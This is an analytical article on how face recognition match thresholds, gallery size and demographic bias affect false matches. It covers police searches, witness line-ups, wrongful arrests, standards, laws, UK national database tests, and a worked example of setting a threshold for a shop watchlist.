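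Even an ideal examiner can't find a true match that the search left off the list, or recover detail that a photograph 14 pixels wide doesn't contain. The honest conclusion for such images is often "inconclusive", which a police force that needs a name may not welcome.

### Witnesses who choose from search results

US police often follow a face search with a photo line-up, in which a witness sees the suspect's photograph among those of five people known to be innocent, called fillers. Argueta and colleagues tested whether gallery size affects the witness's choice. Each of 104 participants from the University of Notre Dame studied a photograph of a man, the "suspect", then sorted eight photographs by whether they showed him. After a short break, each participant looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether any showed him.

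Each participant did this for six suspects. All the photographs were police mugshots of Black men. The five fillers for each suspect were always the same. The sixth photograph was either another picture of the suspect or the top-ranked stranger from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. In the last three rows of the table, the right answer was to choose nobody.

| Sixth photograph | Chose the sixth photograph | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
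|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Top stranger from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top stranger from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top stranger from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants chose the stranger from the largest gallery 2.4 times as often as the average filler. For the two smaller galleries the figure was about 1.3, so those line-ups were nearly fair.

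The effect appears only at 24,000 photographs, and gallery size may not fully explain it. Enlarging the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photographs raised the average similarity score between the suspect and the highest-scoring stranger from 0.18 to 0.25. The increase to 24,000 was less than fivefold but raised the score to 0.41. That jump could have been exaggerated because the largest gallery came from a later version of the mugshot collection, or because only six suspects appeared in those line-ups.

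Argueta and colleagues also report that witnesses were more confident in their wrong choices when the gallery was large, but the evidence for this is weak. Confidence averaged 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference in confidence between the largest and smallest galleries was not statistically significant. These averages also include people who chose fillers.

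The risk of misidentification in real cases could be higher or lower than in the experiment. Police galleries are much larger, with 49 million photographs in the Williams search, so the top-ranked stranger may look far more like the culprit. But the experiment put the top-ranked stranger straight into the line-up, while a police examiner might have rejected him. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an examiner would change the outcome, because all the top candidates in a large gallery look more like the probe.

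In the table, witnesses shown the largest gallery chose the sixth photograph 54.9% of the time when it showed the suspect and 20.2% of the time when it showed the lookalike, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If there is a 30% chance before the line-up that the police have the right man, the witness's choice raises it to 54%. With the gallery of 500, the ratio is 6.7 and the probability rises to 74%.

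The witness's choice is such weak evidence because the search and the witness both rely on the suspect's resemblance to the culprit. An innocent man whom the search returned because he looks like the culprit is likely to look like him to the witness too. In the Williams case the overlap was almost complete, since the person who chose his photograph had seen only the security footage, not the theft itself.

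In another Detroit case, a face search led police to Porcha Woodruff, and a carjacking victim then picked her out from an old driving licence photograph. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the carjacker had not mentioned a pregnancy. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in her lawsuit that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. The American Psychological Association advises in its guidelines that police should have evidence against a person before including them in a line-up, and Indiana now requires evidence beyond the face search.

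### Jacksonville and the Kentucky ruling

Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes several wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to officers who treated search candidates as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of one of these people, a 38-year-old it calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the record of the case expunged, but a police report remained.

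Robert Dillon is suing over an arrest in nearby Jacksonville Beach that followed an incident at a McDonald's. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer who applied for the warrant left out several facts that pointed away from him:

- The photograph used for the search was of low quality.
- Licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident.
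- The culprit was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state.
- Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's.

These are one side's allegations, but they show that evidence unrelated to a person's appearance, such as a licence plate record, can correct a search. Suppose that plate readers near a crime scene would record half of culprits' cars and one in 40 of other people's. If a person had a 30% probability of being the culprit, a record of their car would raise it to 90%, and the absence of one would lower it to 18%.

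CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests or how many innocent people lacked the evidence to clear themselves.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face search, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed with evidence that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, accusing him of relying solely on the match. According to his complaint, the department's own policy treats a match as only a lead. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet takes the same position in its model policy for police.

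On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit *Osorio v. Kilmer*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. At this stage of the case, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

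Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable. The ruling concerns a match without corroboration. Woodruff, whom both a search and a witness had picked out, lost her suit against the Detroit police in 2025. Courts still have to decide how much a witness's choice corroborates a match when the search determined whose photograph the witness saw.

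## What suppliers, standards, laws and police forces say about thresholds

Corroboration protects people after a search has produced a match, and the threshold, T, determines how many matches there are to corroborate. Written guidance on T varies widely. Some specifies a score on one supplier's scale, some sets an error rate for a single comparison or a whole search, and some only requires suppliers to publish their accuracy. Rule-makers rarely set the share of hits that must be correct, because they can't know how many of a user's searches will be for people who are in the database.

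### Supplier advice and technical standards

Amazon's Rekognition still defaults to a similarity threshold of 80% for face searches, the setting the ACLU used in its test on members of Congress. For public safety, Amazon's developer guide recommends 99% or higher, along with human review. Both numbers are raw scores, and the advice is the same for 1,000 faces as for 10 million. By the binomial formula, the larger collection would produce 10,000 times as many false matches on average. Amazon labels each collection with the version of the face model that built it, and users can't mix faces from different versions. But it recommends 99% for every version, so a customer who moves to a new one has to check whether 99% still gives the same error rate.

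An error rate for single comparisons transfers between products more easily, because each supplier can find the T that produces it on its own scale. NIST's digital identity guidelines, written for US federal agencies, require biometric logins to have a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better. That may be adequate for unlocking a laptop, but at the same FMR, about 92% of non-mated searches of 25,000 entries would return at least one wrong entry. The FBI's minimum rarity for DNA searches has the same weakness.

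The ISO/IEC standard for biometric testing, 19795-1:2021, specifies how to measure and report error rates but doesn't set an acceptable one, so a laboratory can comply fully and still report a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 40%.

A companion standard, 19795-10:2024, covers differences between demographic groups. According to NIST, it requires two summary measures:

- The maximum over the geometric mean is the worst-off group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates.
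- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when every group has the same error rate and rises towards 1 as the errors concentrate in one group.

Both measures describe a gap at one threshold and can change a lot at another.

NIST gives the most complete advice. It points out that operators often adopt the supplier's recommended threshold, which the supplier may have calibrated on people unlike those the operator will search for. It suggests commissioning external tests before deployment and then testing the operational system, with bulk offline searches if needed to get enough data. The operator should set the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR, because a system usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the probe.

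If everyone is searched with the same threshold, protecting the group with the highest false positive rate means raising T for all groups. In NIST's toy gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, the FPIR was 0.2 for women and 0.008 for men. An operator who wants an FPIR of at most 0.008 for both sexes has to make false matches between women 25 times rarer. If each extra point of score divides the FMR by ten, T has to rise by 1.4, which will make the system miss more true matches of both sexes. NIST leaves the choice of target FPIR to the operator.

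### Laws in Virginia and the European Union

Since July 2022, Virginia law has allowed local police to use face recognition only if the algorithm has achieved "at least 98 percent true positives" on a relevant dataset in a NIST test, with minimal variation in performance between demographic groups. The 98% is 1 minus the false negative identification rate (FNIR). The law doesn't specify the threshold T, the size of the gallery or an acceptable false positive identification rate (FPIR).

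Those omissions matter because Yitu's algorithm would pass or fail Virginia's test depending on the threshold. In NIST's 2018 test, it ranked 99.45% of true matches first without a threshold, but found 88.9% with the threshold set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. Another part of Virginia's law, which bars police from using a face match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, probably protects people better.

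The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a number. It classes remote biometric identification, which covers searches for people who aren't actively taking part, as high-risk and puts duties on suppliers and users:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier has to declare in the instructions along with the metrics used.
- Article 13 requires the instructions to cover foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups.
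- Article 14 bars users from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and migration authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

A supplier might try to satisfy Article 15 with a one-to-one error rate, from which a buyer can learn little about how accurate a search will be. But a growing gallery is clearly a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy, so a strict reading of Article 13 would require suppliers to explain its effect.

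These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. A separate ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

### Rules for live facial recognition in Britain

No British statute specifies an error rate for police use of live facial recognition. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists the laws that forces have to follow, including the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010, which also apply to many other activities. College of Policing guidance instead suggests an FPIR of no more than 1 in 1,000. Because this is a rate per search, a force has to check it again whenever its watchlist grows. Meeting the limit doesn't determine what share of alerts are correct.

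Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the UK's Immigration Enforcement service has its own rules covering accuracy thresholds, safeguards for watchlists and cooperation with the police.

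A government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, shows what an operator can publish after each deployment. Over three days at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942, with T at 0.64. It raised no alerts, so the log gives an incorrect alert rate of 0. With so few faces, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 680, so the deployment can't show whether the system meets the police limit of 1 in 1,000. The log also omits the software version, which readers need to interpret the 0.64 threshold.

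| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's guidance | A score of 99% for public safety | Gallery size, prior, groups, model version |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1:2021 | How to measure and state error rates, including N and T | Acceptable error rates |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 | How to summarise gaps between groups | The size of an acceptable gap |
| NIST's advice | FPIR for each T and N, with T set for the worst-off group | The target FPIR |
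| Virginia's law | 98% true positives in a NIST test | T, gallery size, FPIR |
| EU AI Act | Declared accuracy, checks by two people | Which metric, what level |
| College of Policing guidance | FPIR of at most 1 in 1,000 | The prior, and so the share of correct alerts |

### The test of the Police National Database

British police also search for faces in old footage, using the Police National Database (PND). It holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people the police have detained, according to a government *Summary* (2025). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of facial records at over 16.5 million. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month with photographs from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. A trained operator looks at the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who also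 reviews it. The police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the database's algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, on photographs of the same 401 extras and police cadets as in its later test of Corsight's live system. The photographs included custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. Most were sharp, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, and only the portraits had controlled lighting.

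The gallery contained about 180,000 custody images of roughly 116,000 people. It had about 30,000 images for each of six groups, which were Asian, Black and white men and Asian, Black and white women. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches and 3,914 non-mated searches, removing the person's own picture from the gallery before each non-mated search.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the true match first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. It ranked the true match second in two of the others and couldn't process the photograph in the third. The table shows what happened as the laboratory raised T, with the FPIR in the last five columns.

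| Threshold T | True matches found | Everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

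At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had about 100 times the false alarm rate of white women, whose rate was 0.1%. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the combined figure for Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women. People aged 21 to 29 had an FPIR of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41. The ratios are imprecise because only 401 people took part and the lowest rates are based on very few false alarms.

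The threshold T also changes how large the measured bias is. Across six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, the ISO/IEC ratio of the worst false alarm rate to the geometric mean is 2.6 at T = 0.70 and 4.5 at T = 0.75. At T = 0.80 the ratio is undefined because the rate for white men rounds to zero. The relative gap between groups widens as T rises, even though every group has fewer false alarms.

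Raising T to 0.90 removes the false alarms, which were heavily biased, but creates a smaller bias in misses. The algorithm found 97.9% of true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. Black men had the lowest rate, 83.0%.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery, and its mix of people is very different. Suppose it mirrors the arrests that the laboratory lists for England and Wales from 2020 to 2022, in which 69% of those arrested were white men and 1% were Black women. It would then hold roughly 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and 84 times as many images of white women. If false matches occur only within groups, the binomial formula gives these rates for a T of 0.80:

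| Person searched for | FPIR in the test | Rough FPIR with 19 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 9.9% | 49% |
| Asian man | 5.3% | 92% |
| Black man | 0.4% | 20% |
| White woman | 0.1% | 8% |

The gap between Black and white women would shrink from about 100 times to six times, and Asian men would replace Black women as the worst-off group. These estimates are rough because they rely on the small sample and on the assumption that the algorithm follows the binomial model. Blurred footage would probably lower the scores and therefore the false alarm rates. The estimates still show that operators can't assume the rates or the ranking of groups from a balanced test gallery will hold for the national database.

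### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

The laboratory's early findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to show that the council ordered an increase in T to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

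According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system uses. But the government's *Summary* reports that the system finds over 99% of true matches at its operational setting. In the laboratory's table, it finds a smaller share at thresholds of 0.85 and above. The operational setting is therefore probably about 0.80 or lower, in the range where false alarms differ most visibly between groups.

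The forces had serious arguments. An investigator with a photograph of a robber loses a lead for good if T hides the right person, while a wrong candidate takes up some of a reviewer's time. NIST sets T to zero for investigations. Forces were also under pressure to search more, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes. The government had commissioned the test alongside work to increase searching. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from PND searches.

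The drop from 56% to 14% isn't enough to work out how many real leads the forces lost. Both rows of the table below use invented numbers that fit the drop.

| Photographs | Searches per 100 with a true match in the database | Lower T: true match found | Lower T: only wrong people returned | Higher T: true match found | Real leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear | 15 | 15 | 41 | 14 | 1 |
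| Mostly poor | 50 | 45 | 11 | 14 | 31 |

The first row resembles the laboratory's test, in which raising T from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of true matches. If real searches were like that, the candidates the forces missed were mostly false. An investigator with blurred footage might fear the result in the second row, because poor image quality lowers the scores of true matches. The laboratory warns that T may need tuning to image quality.

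Some evidence supports the first row. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 57 positive matches or leads from the 3,813 PND searches that Police Scotland ran in 2023–24, or 1.5%. If other forces did no better, a higher threshold could have lost them at most 1.5 leads per 100 searches, and nearly all of the lists that disappeared would have produced no lead. But the Commissioner also found that low-quality Scottish custody images make the searches less effective, so English forces may well have had more success. Police Scotland didn't collect the data needed to evaluate the tool. A count of confirmed leads at each threshold would have settled the argument between the chiefs and the forces far better than a count of searches that returned someone.

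The cost of false candidates falls on people in the database. The laboratory points out that a false match in this kind of search doesn't directly affect the person in the probe photograph, who is unknown, but may make an enrolled person a suspect. It also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people searched for matched the arrest figures:

| Setting | Non-mated searches that return anyone | Black women's share of top candidates | White men's share of top candidates |
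|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 4% | 47% |
| T at 0.70 | 13% | 9% | 29% |

The threshold more than doubles Black women's share of first-place results, but searches that put a Black woman first fall from about 4 in 100 to 1.2 in 100. Searches that put a white man first fall from 47 in 100 to about 4. The threshold helps everyone, but it helps white men most. Black women make up 1% of the arrests and are heavily overrepresented with or without it.

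The mix of people the police search for can matter more than the algorithm. The laboratory found that Black women's share of top candidates at a T of 0.70 fell from 37% to 9% when it replaced an equal mix of probes with the arrest mix. This partly supports the forces' position, since changing T can't remove an imbalance that starts with the choice of whom to search for. It doesn't resolve the objection raised by Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition. He asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases", and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

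### The regulator, the replacement and the inspectors

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The government published the report on 4 December 2025, and the regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) quotes deputy commissioner Emily Keaney calling it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

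The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, criticised the police for deploying the technology without adequate safeguards. It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said that this was "more by luck than design".

The Home Office's main answer was a new algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias", and the government's summary more cautiously describes it as usable at settings with no significant demographic variation. This assurance is weaker than it sounds because the old algorithm could also run at settings without significant variation in false alarms. The laboratory found that the old algorithm's differences in false alarms were not statistically significant at 0.85, although its FPIR was 1.2% for Black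 women and zero for white people. At 0.90 it produced no false alarms, but forces rejected a higher threshold because it returned too few candidates. A more useful comparison would measure how many true matches each algorithm finds, using images of the quality that police actually have, at thresholds where false alarms are equally rare for every group.

The government planned to test the new algorithm operationally in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

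Searches now return candidates more often than before the dispute. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a supplier of face comparison software, cites inspectorate figures showing that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That leaves people with about 216,000 searches to review, compared with about 41,000 at the 14% rate that the higher threshold produced in 2024. The rise from 56% to 74% could come from a lower threshold, a larger database, better photographs or a different way of counting, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing the threshold.

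The inspectors' findings weaken the forces' strongest argument, that people catch the false candidates. Some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of old images, "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't make enough corroborating enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred photographs and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

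Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted. Besides the privacy problem, this enlarges the gallery and exposes people who shouldn't be in it to false matches.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's possibilities and said policing remained committed to ethical and proportionate use. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treated results as evidence rather than as a probability score. Calling the result a probability score also overstates it, because a similarity score isn't a probability.

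Most of the official recommendations concern management. The ICO's August 2026 audit report asked forces for clear senior oversight, training, better records, and limits on where images come from and how long forces keep them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The inspectors called for a clearer statutory framework and stronger national standards. A week before their report, the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of such technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

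## How to set, test and state a threshold

None of these rules gives an operator a value of T that fits its own gallery, so the operator has to work one out. Suppose a shop has a watchlist of 20,000 banned people, with one photograph of each. A face recognition system uses cameras at the entrances to compare every visitor with the list. The shop has 50,000 visitors a day, five of whom are on the list.

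### From false alerts to a threshold

The shop first has to decide what staff will do after an alert, because that determines how much harm each error does and who suffers it. In NIST's examples, an airline loses money from a false match at a boarding gate, while a false match at a stadium that looks for banned fans harms a bystander. The shop is like the stadium, because a false alert puts an innocent customer under suspicion, while a miss means the shop loses some stock. The shop decides that a member of staff will compare the faces after an alert, and that nobody will approach a customer on the alert alone.

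It then records the number of photographs in the gallery (20,000), the number of searches a day (50,000) and the prior probability that a visitor is on the list (1 in 10,000). The prior is the hardest to know in advance. The shop can start with a guess based on past incidents and correct it later by dividing the number of confirmed alerts by the share of listed visitors the system finds. For example, if the system finds 80% of listed visitors, four confirmed alerts a day imply five listed visitors a day, or 1 in 10,000 searches.

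Next, the shop chooses how many false alerts it can tolerate. If it settles on one a day, the target is

FPIR = tolerable false alerts ÷ non-mated searches = 1 ÷ 49,995 ≈ 2 in 100,000

Under the binomial model, that requires an FMR of about one in a billion. The supplier may say which T achieves this, but the shop should treat that value as a starting point and search its own gallery with images from its own cameras. It can run the system for some weeks without sending alerts to staff, while reviewers sort the highest-scoring results into true and false matches. To measure misses, which this won't reveal, the shop enrols volunteers and has them walk past the cameras on different days.

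The results in the table are invented. Each extra point of score divides the FMR by ten, and true-match scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10.7 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold T | False alerts a day | FNIR | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 3% | 4.8 | 5% |
| 8 | 10 | 9% | 4.6 | 31% |
| 9 | 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 36% | 3.2 | 97% |

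The shop sets the threshold T at 9, and four out of five alerts are right. A year later it joins a national scheme that pools watchlists, and its gallery grows to 200,000 people. None of the people added ever visit the shop. At the same T, it now gets about ten false alerts a day and still four correct ones, so under a third of alerts are right. Staff have no obvious reason to trust the alerts less, because the software, cameras and threshold haven't changed.

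Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing T. In 50,000 searches a day, the system makes two mistakes with the small gallery, one false alert and one miss, and 11 with the large gallery. Switching the cameras off would produce five mistakes, because the five listed visitors would walk in unnoticed, and would be 99.99% accurate. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021), a tutorial on software that judges whether two recordings have the same speaker, explains that a decision that uses the prior and the evidence correctly never makes more errors than one based on the prior alone. A fixed threshold can produce more, as it does here with the large gallery.

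Choosing the T with the highest accuracy can also hide how many mated searches are rejected. When Pangelinan and colleagues did this for their smallest photographs, instead of using the T that balanced the two error rates, accuracy rose by at most 2.8 percentage points, but the share of mated searches accepted fell to as little as 46%.

### Weighing a false alert against a miss

*Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) describes a rule for verdicts: convict if the odds of guilt exceed the cost of a false conviction divided by the cost of a false acquittal. The same rule works for any action:

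act if posterior odds > cost of a false action ÷ cost of a missed one

Suppose the shop considers it ten times as bad to eject an innocent customer as to miss a listed one. To eject someone, it then needs odds above 10 to 1 that the person is listed, or a probability of 91%. An average alert with the small gallery falls short, with odds of 4 to 1. Sending someone to look might be only a tenth as bad as a miss. That needs odds above 1 to 10, so it is worth doing even with the large gallery, where the odds are 4 to 10.

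Staff then check each alert. If they accept 90% of correct alerts and 20% of false ones, their agreement multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by 4.5. With equally careful staff, the odds rise to 18 to 1 for the small gallery, which justifies ejecting the customer, but only to 1.8 to 1 for the large gallery, which doesn't.

Staff also have their own threshold, which can drift. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models this for fingerprint examiners, using the results of Ulery and colleagues. At the examiners' usual level of caution, an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering that level by a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halves the ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduces the ratio to 39. A manager who urges guards to catch more thieves could therefore cause more wrongful ejections without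 changing T.

The rule also shows how the shop's choice of T weighs missed visitors against false alerts. Lowering T slightly adds only alerts that barely reach it, and these are much less likely to be correct than the average alert. An alert that scores exactly 9 has about a 23% chance of being correct, or odds of 0.3 to 1. By accepting one false alert a day, the shop has in effect decided that missing a listed visitor is as bad as about three false alerts. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, T should be about 9.5.

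Brümmer and colleagues object to setting T by a fixed false alarm rate. Operators who do so avoid stating a prior and costs, but a badly chosen rate does the same harm as a badly chosen prior. They are right that the costs still matter, but a shop manager can probably judge how many false alerts a day are tolerable more easily than the ratio of two costs, and can use the implied ratio as a check.

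The odds in this rule concern only identity, so the shop also has to consider whether the person belongs on the list. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* makes a similar point about trials. A court needs a false positive rate to decide guilt, but it also has to consider whether the offender left the trace at all.

### How large the test has to be

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) gives two rules for the size of a test, one of which is the rule of three. If n independent searches produce no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n, because a system with that rate has only about a 5% chance of making no errors in n searches. To show that its FPIR is no higher than 2 in 100,000, the shop needs 3 ÷ 0.00002 = 150,000 error-free searches, or three days of visitors.

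A test that requires zero errors in 150,000 searches is very hard to pass. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the target of 2 in 100,000 would make three errors on average and fail 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the target. A test long enough to produce some errors is more informative. Under the rule of 30, a tester who sees 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a rate of 2 in 100,000, seeing 30 errors takes about 1.5 million searches, or a month of visitors.

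Misses take much less testing to measure because they are common. At an FNIR of 20%, 150 volunteers who each walk past once would produce about 30 misses.

Both rules assume independent searches, but a shop's customers come back. One regular who resembles someone on the list could trigger all 30 false alerts. ISO/IEC also warn of "golden faces", enrolled people who account for most of the false matches. The shop should therefore count the different people in the test as well as the searches.

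The shop can save time by testing against a larger gallery. With 200,000 photographs of similar people, false alerts would be ten times as common, so 150,000 searches would produce about 30. The shop can then divide the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate for its own gallery, provided it has checked at two gallery sizes that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) grows in proportion to the number of photographs.

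The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows why the size matters. It covers the product due to replace the one British police use now. With T at 3,500 and a gallery of 180,000 images, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 mated searches and returned nobody in 3,914 non-mated ones, a result the laboratory calls "perfect".

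By the rule of three, the result is compatible with an FPIR of up to about 1 in 1,300. Counting only the 401 people who took part raises that limit to about 1 in 130. If the FPIR in the test was 1 in 1,300, about 8% of non-mated searches would return someone from a gallery of 19 million, the size of the police's current database.

The laboratory's other figures suggest a lower rate. Raising T from 1,860 to 2,343 cut FPIR from 10% to 1%, a tenfold reduction for 483 points. On that trend, the highest wrong score in 3,914 searches should be about 3,100, close to the actual 3,051. At a threshold of 3,500, the trend gives an FPIR of about 1 in 25,000 for the test gallery and about 0.4% for a gallery of 19 million images. But the laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores were as high as those of true matches, and a national gallery contains many twins. The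 published result is an FPIR of 0.0% with no margin of error, which the standard allows because uncertainty estimates are optional.

### The customers with the most false alerts

The shop then repeats the calculation for each group of visitors. Suppose one visitor in ten belongs to a group that accounts for 60% of the false alerts. The group's FPIR is 0.6 ÷ 5,000, or 12 in 100,000, compared with about 0.9 in 100,000 for everyone else.

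If the shop follows NIST's advice to set T for the worst-off group, it has to cut false matches to a sixth, which raises T from 9 to about 9.8. False alerts fall to one every six days, and 95% of alerts are correct, but the system misses 33% of listed visitors instead of 20%. The test would also take 30 days instead of three, because its 150,000 searches would have to be for members of this group.

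The shop could instead use two thresholds, with T at 9.8 for the worst-off group and about 8.7 for everyone else. Both groups would then have an FPIR of 2 in 100,000, and the system would find slightly more listed people than with T at 9 for everyone. However, if true matches score the same in both groups, equalising the FPIR would make the miss rates unequal, at 33% of listed people in the first group and 15% in the other.

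Separate thresholds also raise legal objections. A customer who scored 8.8 could complain that the shop had flagged them only because of their race or sex. In Britain the Equality Act 2010 bars shops from treating customers less favourably on those grounds, and it allows no general defence of proportionality for such direct discrimination. American courts apply their strictest test to government decisions based on race, so police would find such thresholds hard to defend. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

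Separate thresholds also raise an ethical objection, because the system would have to guess each visitor's race and sex from their face to apply the right one. It would misclassify some people and have no good category for others. Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a single one already gives some groups many more false alerts, but that is a strong argument for a better algorithm or a higher T for everyone. A less contentious remedy is to replace or remove the enrolled photographs that attract the most false matches, which doesn't require classifying visitors.

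### Other ways to handle a growing gallery

Staff can learn a fixed T, an auditor can check that nobody has changed it, and it is the same for everyone. If a customer disputes an alert, an expert can compare the two photographs again and see whether the score reaches T, as long as the score depends only on those photographs. But a fixed T still looks valid when conditions have changed since the test. The shop can limit this problem by stating the range in which T is valid, such as "up to 20,000 photographs".

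Or the shop can raise T as the gallery grows, to hold FPIR constant. At 200,000 entries the shop's options are:

| Option | T | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep T | 9 | 10 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Raise T with N | 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Remove the 180,000 people who never visit | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 80% |

Raising T solves most of the problem, but the shop loses nearly one correct alert a day to keep gallery entries that are of no use to it. Pruning the gallery is better where the operator can tell who is likely to visit.

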